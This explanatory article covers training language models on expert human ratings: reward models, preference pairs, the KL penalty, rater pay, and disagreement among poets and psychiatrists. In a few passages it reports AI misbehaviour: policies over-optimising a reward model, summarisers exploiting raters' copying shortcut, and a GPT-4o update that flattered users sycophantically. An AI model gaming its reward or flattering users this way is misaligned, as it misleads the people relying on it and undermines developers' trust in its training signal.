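# Expert human feedback as a reward signal for language models

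## What training on expert ratings means, and when it is used

Training on expert ratings is a way to improve a language model using skilled people's judgements of its output. Software turns the judgements into numbers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output that scored well. AI developers use this method for work whose quality no program can check, such as legal drafts, designs and poems.

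Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers, has advertised $150 an hour for poets. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, described two versions of the job to the economist Tyler Cowen in an October 2025 podcast, Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. The poet either writes a rubric, a marking scheme much like the one an English professor would apply to student essays, or reads two of the model's poems and picks the better one.

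In the second version, the model might write two poems in response to a request for one about a goldfish, and the poet chooses the better one. The developer records the request, both poems and the poet's choice as one row in a table, rather than giving the choice to the model as advice. With thousands of these rows, the developer can train a second model to predict which of two poems the poet would choose. The second model then scores hundreds of thousands of new poems, almost none of which a poet will ever read, and the developer uses those scores to adjust the first model. An afternoon of the poet's ratings can therefore slightly change what the model writes for every user. Foody says this reach is why his company can pay so well.

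### Imitation and reward

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (usually a word or part of a word) that might come next. To write, it draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce a different poem each time. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and error, a system that picks an action in each situation is called a *policy*. A language model in training is a policy in which each prompt is a situation and each output is an action.

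The most direct way to teach a language model a skill is supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts with good answers and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to each successive word of those answers, which teaches it to imitate them. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments from 2019 and 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that the model copies mediocre examples along with excellent ones. He adds that because the model sees only other people's text during training, it gets no practice at recovering from its own errors.

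In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the *policy*) writes an output, the output receives a number (the *reward*), and the training algorithm makes high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. This doesn't require anyone to write a right answer, but someone has to supply the rewards, which is difficult because a training run needs so many. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the policy wrote two million short passages over one training run. A poet who spent a minute rating each passage, at $150 an hour, would need about 33,000 hours and cost $5 million.

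A *reward model* gets around this by predicting the human rating and standing in for the rater during training. Branwen describes this as having the network "imitate human critics, not experts". Ziegler and colleagues trained reward models for two writing-style tasks and needed only 5,000 human choices per task. At a minute per choice, each task would take 83 hours of rating, or $12,500 at the poet's rate.

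### From a choice to a score

The usual raw material is the *preference pair*: two outputs for the same prompt, with a mark saying which is better. A pair contains no scores, and reinforcement learning needs scores. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for working out strengths from head-to-head results. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train a reward model. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is

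$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the two goldfish poems scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Since e^1.5 is about 4.48 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, the predicted probability that the poet chooses the first poem is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The correction is small if the poet chose the first poem, and nearly three times as large if the poet chose the second, which had a predicted probability of only 27%.

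Only the gap between the scores matters in this formula. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. A reward of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and researchers rescale the scores. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, set the average score of the starting model's outputs to zero. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings is used to estimate who will win. A gap of one unit of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for mistakes by assuming that the rater answers at random a tenth of the time, which would lower the 73% to 71%.

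A second formula restrains the policy. A reward model that has learned from a few thousand rows is informative about poems resembling those rows. A policy that simply chases the score can drift into strange text on which the score means little, and from there into over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the expert's own opinion falls. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

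$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt and y is the output. π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives that output, ρ(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets how large the penalty is. Suppose training has made the policy 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain poem. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, and a score of 1.5 becomes a reward of 1.2. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the penalty equals β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

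The penalty keeps the policy's outputs in the range where the reward model is reliable, and makes the policy less likely to write the same thing every time. In the style experiments it was also part of the task, because the raters judged only style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the policy close to the starting model.

### The method from 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had contractors watch pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and pick the better clip in three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward by hand. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using a version of the language model GPT-2, and people preferred the tuned model's continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time.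 They also trained models to summarize, using 60,000 human choices, but these models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some raters used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. Branwen then tried OpenAI's released code on poetry and music, with roughly 7,400 ratings, and saw no clear gain; in a blind test the tuned samples won 93 of 210 comparisons. Branwen mainly suspected that there were too few ratings. Stiennon, Ziegler, Lowe and colleagues did better in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) with a large, carefully collected set of comparisons, producing summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the human-written reference summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied the approach to instructions of all kinds, in the models OpenAI named InstructGPT.

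The raters in the early work were mostly contractors without special training. One of the aims Christiano and colleagues listed was for non-experts to be able to teach the system. Training on expert ratings uses nearly the same method, but the raters are experts.

### What "little good training data" covers

Ziegler and colleagues intended training on human feedback for tasks where example data are missing or insufficient and any reward a programmer could write would be a poor proxy for the real goal. Both conditions have to hold, because imitation may be enough when there are enough good examples, and expert ratings are unnecessary when a reliable automatic check exists.

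In some fields, examples are unavailable because the good work is private. Cowen suggested in the interview that economics journals send their submissions and referee reports to companies that train models, and that universities do the same with recordings of their seminars. Foody said he would gladly have both. These sources contain a lot of expert judgement that is already written down or easy to record.

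The internet holds an enormous amount of poetry, good and bad together, with no reliable labels of quality. A model trained on all of it can produce an average poem on demand. Branwen expected that adding star ratings to the training text and then asking the model for a five-star poem would fail, reasoning that quality is far subtler than author or genre, which models do learn from such tags.

Some expert skill has never been written down. Foody says that in many areas of law the right approach to a problem exists mainly in experts' heads, and that models will struggle there until someone creates the data. He sells such data, so he has an interest in making this claim, but it is plausible. A filed brief contains the arguments a lawyer kept, with little about which ones she dropped or why.

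In mathematics and programming, by contrast, developers can often replace expert ratings with a *verifiable reward*, which comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or a final answer matches the known one. Each check takes little compute, so a model can attempt a problem many thousands of times and learn from every attempt. The model may still find a way to pass a weak test, but it has no imperfect imitation of a human judge to exploit. Models advanced fastest in these fields up to late 2026, in large part because of verifiable rewards.

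A single request can combine a requirement that code can check with one that it can't. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the first letters but not whether the poem is good.

Developers have also tried to measure quality by formula. For summaries, the usual measure was ROUGE, which counts how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that human judges rated summaries optimised for a reward model's score above those optimised for ROUGE. So when quality is a matter of judgement, a model trained to imitate human judges can be a better target than a formula that measures something else. However, the study used ordinary readers and short texts, so it provides little evidence of how well a reward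 model can imitate a specialist.

### Why people can rate what they cannot supply

A field without good examples may still have people who can recognize good work. Lambert says one of the main reasons the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. The robot experiments are the extreme case, because no person can demonstrate the right movements for a body with many joints and a shape unlike a human's, but anyone can see whether it landed a backflip. Poets can write example poems, but a good poem may take a week, while comparing two drafts may take a few minutes, so the developer gets many more judgements than poems for the same fee.

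How much time this saves depends on the work. Raters needed only three to five seconds for a video clip, but a lawyer who compares two long memos has to read both and perhaps look up the cases. Ziegler and colleagues showed their raters four outputs at a time instead of two, so that they got more use out of each reading of the prompt. The copied summaries suggest that haste can also make ratings less reliable, because the raters seem to have relied on a shortcut that the policy then learned to satisfy.

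Another advantage of ratings over examples is that they apply to the model's own outputs. If a model ends every poem on the same consoling image, a rater will notice by the tenth poem, while a developer who only buys excellent poems as examples may never find out. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the outputs come from the model in training or a closely related one, because each family of models has its own tendencies, though he adds that this is poorly documented.

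Ziegler and colleagues tested something close to it. They trained one summarising policy with a reward model based only on the starting model's outputs, and another with a reward model that they kept updating on new human choices as the policy changed. Raters preferred the second policy's summaries of Reddit posts 71% of the time. On the style tasks, updating the reward model made no difference. Fresh ratings seem to matter more as the task gets harder and the policy moves further from its starting point, but two kinds of task are weak evidence for a general rule.

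A preference pair can also be useful when both outputs are poor because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the other one. A model that cannot yet write an acceptable legal memo can still learn from a lawyer's choice between two bad ones, even though none of its memos would be good enough for a collection of good examples.

### Who does the rating, and for how much

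Wages for this work were modest at first. Quartz, following a report by the news site Rest of World, described data companies recruiting novelists and poets through adverts that read like gig work. In one such advert, Scale AI, a large data company, sought professional poets to rank a model's responses, write short stories and check facts for about $25 an hour. The undated advert, *AI Training for Poetry Writing*, remains on the job board of Coatue, an investor.

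Top rates are now far higher. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reported that some bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors were earning hundreds of dollars an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by October 2026 recruiters were advertising hourly rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Experts made up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

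Those headline figures are unusual. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, across 3,262 adverts for AI training work of all kinds. Rates also vary widely within a field. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* showed $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another.

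The tasks vary with the profession. A December 2026 advert, AITraining.jobs' *Professional Designers*, offers designers $120 an hour to produce original work from a brief and then critique AI-generated designs against the same brief, so the same person supplies both examples and ratings. Mercor hires from many professions so that models learn core skills in a more human-like way, according to Fortune (2026). Reporters do what amounts to editing. They judge whether a model's text is clear, accurate and well structured, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. In her Wired essay *I Work in Hollywood*, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler recalls a colleague telling her that Mercor was paying writers $150 an hour and that it was easy money.

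An hourly rate is a poor guide to income when the hours are unreliable. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). If that figure is right, the average is about $133 per person per day, less than the poet's rate for one hour. In a passage excerpted by Longreads (2026), Fowler counts seven projects on four platforms that hired her and then abruptly dropped her between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as it can. Josh Dzieza, who spoke with dozens of such workers for The Verge, found a similar pattern, and the summary in Longreads describes the work as low-paying and precarious.

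Less is public about the buyers. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for preference data costs around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. He expects the buyer to discard more data from the early batches than from later ones, while both sides work out what they want. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it. It is also not public how much of the latest models' training relies on human preferences and how much on preferences generated by other AI models.

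## How expert judgement differs from a crowd's, and how far experts agree

A specialist can cost a developer several times as much per hour as a crowd worker. Paying the difference makes sense only if the specialist would choose different outputs. Agreement among specialists also matters, because a model that learns from several who disagree may receive contradictory rewards.

### Poems that editors choose and crowds don't

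Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015), in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, collected crowd ratings of 90 short contemporary poems from three sources. Thirty had appeared in *Poetry*, one of the field's most prestigious magazines. Another 30 came from small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and the last 30 came from the beginners' section of a critique forum, where the researchers skipped any poem a moderator had praised. People in the United States rated the poems on scales from −4 to +4 through Crowdflower, a site for small paid tasks. The average quality scores were 1.40 for the beginners' poems, 0.67 for the small magazines and 0.23 for *Poetry*. The raters also liked the beginners' poems most and thought those poets the most skilful. The professional poems scored clearly higher only on novelty.

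Careless raters would have scored the three groups about the same, so carelessness doesn't explain this. Lamb and colleagues suspected that the professional poems were too hard, and *Poetry* does publish a discussion guide to help its readers. The researchers repeated the experiment with children's poems, ten by established authors such as Shel Silverstein and ten by amateurs. The crowd no longer preferred the amateurs, but it showed no significant preference for the professionals either. No poet or editor rated anything in these experiments. Acceptance by a magazine stands in for expert judgement, and Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that editors have cultural biases.

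Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, found that lay readers preferred AI poems to those of well-known poets. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and the first five that ChatGPT 3.5 produced in each poet's style. In one experiment, 1,634 people guessed which poems were human and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. Nine in ten of them read poetry a few times a year or less. In another experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on seven-point scales. The AI poems scored about one point higher for overall quality, and every AI poem scored higher than every human one.

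Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and thought the AI poems staggeringly banal. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) also shows that anyone who knows what to look for can easily tell them from the human poems. His rule labels a poem as AI if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB, and it is right about 88% of the time. He suggests that Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better with the public than the rather difficult poets in the experiment. He accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and thinks that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem "may be perfectly reasonable".

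The gap between experts and crowds is smaller for some kinds of writing. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) compared experts' and novices' ratings of students' short stories. The correlation was 0.71, so one set of ratings accounts for about half the variation in the other. Novices presumably misunderstand less in a student's story than in a poem from *Poetry* because the story is easier to follow.

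Language models are an alternative to both crowds and experts. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, gave the 90 poems from the 2015 experiment to two language models. The crowd's quality ratings had correlated at −0.33 with the prestige of the source. When Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, judged the poems' quality in batches of 15, the correlation reached 0.87. Most of the poems had been online for about a decade, so the model's training data may have included some of them, along with the name of the magazine. If the result holds for new poems, a developer could start from the model's judgements and pay poets to correct them.

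### Faults that users miss

With poems, the crowd and the experts mostly like different things. In some other work, the crowd misses things an expert would notice. For example, a reader who doesn't compare a fluent translation closely with the original can miss a serious error. Freitag and colleagues, in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), had professional translators mark the errors in machine and human translations. The resulting ranking of translation systems differed substantially from the crowd workers' ranking, and the professionals clearly preferred the human translations.

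Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, looked for hidden faults in emotional support. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no role instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models coded the replies. Both roles made the replies more comforting. But as a friend, the model agreed more with the user about what had gone wrong and who was to blame, and offered fewer other ways of seeing it, while as a therapist it did the reverse. These shifts were modest, about a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation.

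Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 lay people coded a sample of the replies. Both annotators marked 30 replies as endorsing the user's view, but a majority of the lay raters did so for only 18 of these. The lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A reward model trained on these ratings would score the two kinds of reply almost the same, so the policy could drift towards either.

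With so few instances, the true detection rate could plausibly lie between 42% and 75%. The annotators recorded behaviours but never said which replies they preferred. Chi and colleagues add that endorsement is sometimes right, for instance when someone really has treated the user unfairly. They did not measure how the replies affected anyone's mood.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) mentions the case. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had felt before the release that something was off, but the company gave more weight to favourable data from users. The testers were right, but one episode doesn't show how often such unease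 is a false alarm, and a developer that delayed a release whenever testers felt uneasy would release very little.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

*Inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which different raters give the same outputs the same ratings. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the outputs themselves:

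$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{outputs}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

Each σ² is a variance. The second term in the denominator grows when some raters are stricter than others, and the third covers everything else, such as one rater's unusual reaction to one output. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

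In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four language models had given to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to agree on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), was poor for every quality, ranging from 0.09 for boundaries (how clearly the reply set out the limits of an AI) to 0.30 for active listening.

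The psychiatrists disagreed more on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores for replies about suicidal thoughts differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues single out suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although their figure for hallucinations is as high as that for suicide. The difference between subjects is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

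In a study by Jafari and colleagues, one psychiatrist gave 332 of 360 AI replies a 2 on boundaries. The first also gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that a second psychiatrist gave a 4. In interviews afterwards, the first explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The third cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a safe but cold reply might make someone close the chat and not try again. The researchers conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, not from measurement error.

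The interviews support that conclusion for boundaries, but the evidence is weaker for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would have been a month later. Some of the disagreement also arose because some raters were stricter than others, which matters less in training than in an exam. If a rater takes a point off every reply, the deduction doesn't affect which of two replies that rater scores higher. Even on boundaries, the ICC was slightly above zero, so the raters were not putting the replies in opposite orders and mostly disagreed about the level. Still, a rater who gives 92% of replies the same mark provides almost no information about which of two replies is better. Asking raters to choose between replies doesn't guarantee agreement either, since interface designers often disagree when they rank designs.

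### What averaging can and can't fix

The usual remedy is to average several raters. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the reliability of the average of k raters, if one rater alone has reliability ρ:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

If a single rater's reliability is 0.2, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 0.43, and the average of sixteen has a reliability of 0.80. The psychiatrists' correctness ratings fit this pattern, with an ICC of 0.204 for one psychiatrist and 0.434 for the average of three. To reach 0.80, a developer would need about ten psychiatrists for active listening and 42 for boundaries.

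Judging 5,000 pairs of poems costs $12,500 with one poet per pair and would cost $200,000 with 16. For the same $200,000, a developer could buy one choice on each of 80,000 pairs and let the reward model average over similar poems. But then no two poets would have judged the same pair, so the developer couldn't measure whether they agree. Jafari and colleagues complain that most of the major publications on training from human feedback report no agreement figures.

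The formula can also estimate one judge's reliability from a panel's. Psychologists often measure creativity with the Consensual Assessment Technique, in which experts rate works independently and without set criteria. Sawicki and colleagues report that panels have about ten judges on average and often reach a reliability between 0.7 and 0.9. If ten judges together reach 0.8, the reliability of one judge is only about 0.29, roughly the same as the psychiatrists' on active listening. A panel can therefore be reliable even when its individual members are not, and a developer who hires only one poet gets the reliability of a single judge.

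Averaging works because random errors cancel out, but Jafari and colleagues object that the differences between their psychiatrists were not random. Suppose half of all psychiatrists would give a reply a 2 for boundaries because it doesn't say that it comes from an AI, and the other half would give it a 4. With enough raters, the average would be highly reliable, but it would be 3, a mark that none of them would give.

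Preference pairs lead to a different result, which is worse for the minority. Suppose 60% of experts prefer reply A because it is cautious, and 40% prefer reply B because it is warm. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these choices with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. It would fit the same gap if all the experts belonged to one school and each chose A 60% of the time. Training then magnifies the gap. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is then e^4.05, or about 58, times as likely to write A as B, so the model would rarely write the kind of reply that 40% of experts preferred.

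### Why some panels agree more

Other studies of mental-health replies have found much better agreement. Most report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which measure how far raters agree beyond chance. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For example, two raters who each answer yes half the time would agree on half the cases by chance. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

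Reese and colleagues had two people answer seven yes-or-no questions about 64 replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.80. In Huang, Chbeir and colleagues' *TherapyGym* (2026), a system for training therapy chatbots, two licensed practitioners of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) scored simulated sessions on 11 skills, and their agreement varied widely between skills.

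| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight qualities, scored 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Huang and colleagues | Two CBT practitioners | 11 therapy skills, scored 0 to 6 | Alpha 0.23 to 0.72 |
| Chi and colleagues | Two annotators with clinical training | Comforting, reframing and endorsing | Kappa 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
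| Reese and colleagues | Two raters without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.80 |

The measures differ, so only large differences in the table mean much. The most obvious explanation for those is that narrow questions are easier to answer. One of the seven yes-or-no questions is whether the reply fails to suggest professional help, which any reader can check. Among the therapy skills, the practitioners agreed most on pacing and homework, and least on guided discovery, where a rater has to judge whether the therapist's questions helped the patient reach a new conclusion.

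But whoever writes a narrow question may already have decided a point that experts dispute. Reese and colleagues count any actionable advice, beyond a referral to professional help, as a fault. One of the three psychiatrists named practical next steps as one of the two things that matter most. These views conflict, at least outside psychosis, but a rater who only checks for advice doesn't have to choose between them. Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists had advised on the questions, and the researchers reworded those that produced poor agreement in three trial cases, which is why two people without clinical training could then agree so well. Their agreement shows that the questions are clear, but not that other clinicians would have chosen the same ones.

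Measured agreement also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. In the ICC formula, suppose the two sources of disagreement add up to a variance of 1. If the outputs have a variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.2. If they have a variance of 1, it is 0.5, although the raters are no better. The psychiatrists' average marks lay between 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, so many replies may have been too similar in quality to separate. By contrast, Huang and colleagues deliberately used a range of stronger and weaker models as therapists, and Chi and colleagues chose replies with both high and low levels of endorsement. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2016), in *Evaluating digital poetry*, saw the same effect with graduate students in digital media, who agreed about the best and worst poems but not about the rest. In training, the outputs to compare usually come from one model answering one prompt,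 so experts will probably agree less on those than on a test set that mixes good and bad models.

Finally, the experts on some panels are more alike than those on others. Jafari and colleagues picked psychiatrists with different specialities and theoretical orientations, but the two annotators in the emotional-support study came from the same counselling programme, and the two CBT practitioners shared a school of therapy and a standard scale for rating it. A developer can therefore raise agreement by hiring similar people, without making the ratings any more correct.

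### What a trainer can do about disagreement

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion among the raters would help, because experts who talk until they agree may only be conforming to one another. They suggest asking each expert to state a clinical approach before rating, then labelling the ratings with that approach. A developer could then train a separate reward model for each approach and choose one to suit the product. A crisis line, for instance, might use the model trained on ratings from clinicians who put safety first. However, each reward model would have only a share of the ratings to learn from. The method also suits a general chatbot less well, since the developer can't know whether the next user is curious or in danger.

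Another option is to reward only what experts agree on. Huang and colleagues kept nine of their 11 therapy skills in the reward and left out guided discovery and the use of CBT techniques. This makes the reward steadier, but it gives the chatbot no credit for two skills that matter a great deal in this kind of therapy. The same rule applied to poetry might reward little besides correct metre.

A developer can also adopt an authority's standard, as Huang and colleagues also did when they scored the sessions on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which supervisors use in accredited training programmes. A therapist of another school might dislike the result, but everyone can see whose standard it is. When ratings are averaged, the standard depends on who was on the panel, and users can't find out who that was.

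Sometimes experts want the same thing and differ only in what they know, so it helps to ask the one who knows the subject best. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) represent a rater's expertise as a number that multiplies the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. If two poems have true scores of 1.5 and 0.5, a rater with an expertise of 1 picks the better poem 73% of the time, a rater with 3 picks it 95% of the time, and a rater with 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. The same rater might have an expertise of 3 for sonnets and 0.2 for haiku.

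Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested whether it helps to choose which teacher answers each question. They used two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and walking, and four simulated teachers who were each reliable on different parts of the task. When the software put each question to a random teacher, the final scores averaged 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When it always asked the teacher with the most expertise on that question, the averages were 756 and 890. The balancing scores varied widely between runs. A more important limitation is that the software was given each teacher's true expertise, which a real developer would have to estimate. The four teachers also shared one goal, and better matching of questions to raters would not reconcile psychiatrists who disagree about what an AI should do.

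Panel members may also have had little chance to become good at the judgement they are asked to make. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. A psychiatrist who rates a single chatbot reply gets very little of that feedback. One of the three psychiatrists pointed out that a reassuring reply might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years, and put the profession's accuracy at predicting suicide risk at only 54%. An expert's rating of whether a reply mentions a helpline therefore deserves more trust than the same expert's rating of how much harm the reply will do.

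Jafari and colleagues suggest that when experts disagree on a type of case, the deployed system should handle such cases more cautiously or pass them to a human. To do this, the developer must keep the individual ratings, which many datasets reduce to a single label.

### Whose taste to reward

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Cowen asked Foody whose side he takes when readers prefer AI poems that people with taste consider worse. Foody said it depends on the goal. He said Mercor generally considers what would please the heaviest users of AI products, which he admitted sometimes differs from what the top 1% of poetry experts would call good. He thought AI developers have to balance the two. For poetry, he would look beyond people with years of schooling to writers whose work is widely read.

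This makes commercial sense, but it weakens the case for hiring poets. A developer who wants to please users can ask them, since they cost nothing and know what they like. A popular poet might still be better than users at imagining a poem that would delight them, but none of the poetry experiments tested that.

Whether users' or experts' judgement should count more probably depends on why they disagree. Experts have the strongest claim when users would change their minds if they knew what the experts know. For example, a user may like a reply that blames all their troubles on a friend, even though it may leave them worse off, and a clinician may see that risk when the user doesn't. A patient would usually want the clinician's view to count, just as the reader of a translated contract would want the translator's. But a reader who enjoys an easy poem has made no mistake, and a poet who marks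 it down has different taste, not better information.

There is still a case for using expert judgement in poetry. Of the 49 original AI poems in the collection that Davis examined, 42 consisted of four-line stanzas. If a developer rewards what most readers like at first sight, the model will probably write even more poems in this form, and one model may write for millions of people. Readers can also come to enjoy harder poems, but only if they have the chance to read them.

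Developers who use expert judges must also decide which experts to choose. Cowen loves older poetry and doesn't trust most contemporary poets to set the standard. He suggested taking judges from the period when an art form was at its peak, such as film critics from the 1960s and 1970s, some of whom are still alive. Foody wants his poets to disagree somewhat, because a panel with too much consensus would miss unusual cases. In the long run he expects models to learn the taste of every decade and draw on whichever suits the user, so the user's preferences would determine which experts' taste the model applies.

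## Scores, comparisons, comments and edits as forms of feedback

After choosing experts, a developer has to decide what kind of feedback to ask them for. A poet who dislikes the last line of a poem can give the poem 4 out of 10, choose another poem over it, comment that the ending is sentimental, or replace the line with a better one.

A score needs the least processing, because the developer can use it directly as the reward for that poem or train a reward model to predict it. A choice between two poems already makes a preference pair. An edit makes one too, if the developer assumes the poet prefers the edited version to the original. With a comment, a language model first rewrites the poem to follow it, and the developer then records the rewrite as better than the original. RLHF-Blender, a software library for training reward models on human feedback, supports all four forms, along with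 demonstrations of good work.

Experts are usually asked to choose between two outputs, because choosing is quick and doesn't require them to agree on what a score of 7 means. Stanford's *CS224R Default Project Guidelines*, a handout for students of reinforcement learning, gives the example of essays, which may be hard to grade even when it is easy to see which of two is better. But a choice records very little. If a poet picks one poem over another, the record doesn't show whether the metre or the ending decided it, or whether both poems were bad. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) argues that two outputs may differ in many ways and be equally flawed. It also argues that choosing between two bad outputs doesn't improve the model, which is too strong, because a lawyer's choice between two bad memos still contains some information. Correcting one of the memos would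 provide more information but take longer.

### Four ways to ask a designer

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off at Apple in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*. They recruited 21 of the company's designers, with between two and more than 30 years of experience, and had each give feedback in four ways on app screens that a language model had designed.

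The model was Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open model that writes code. It wrote 32 web pages for each of about 200 short descriptions. UIClip, an existing model that scores screenshots of interfaces, then picked the best eight of each 32 so that the designers wouldn't spend time on obviously broken pages.

Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each form of feedback, in random order. For rankings, designers saw two screenshots and chose the better one or, if both were poor, the better starting point. For comments, they typed a list of criticisms of one screenshot. For sketches, they drew boxes or points on a screenshot and attached a short remark to each. For revisions, they opened the page in a design program and edited it.

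Rankings and revisions gave preference pairs directly. To turn comments into pairs, Wu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite the page's code to follow them. They treated sketches the same way, except that software first found the part of the page that overlapped most with each box and gave the model the code for that part along with the remark.

Six members of the research team then picked the better design in each of a sample of the pairs, without knowing which version the designer's feedback favoured or what kind of feedback had produced it. They made 695 choices in all.

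| Form | Pairs from 21 designers | Pairs per designer in 10.5 minutes | Judges who agreed with the designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 51 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 7 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 9 | 63.6% |
| Revisions | 64 | 3 | 76.1% |

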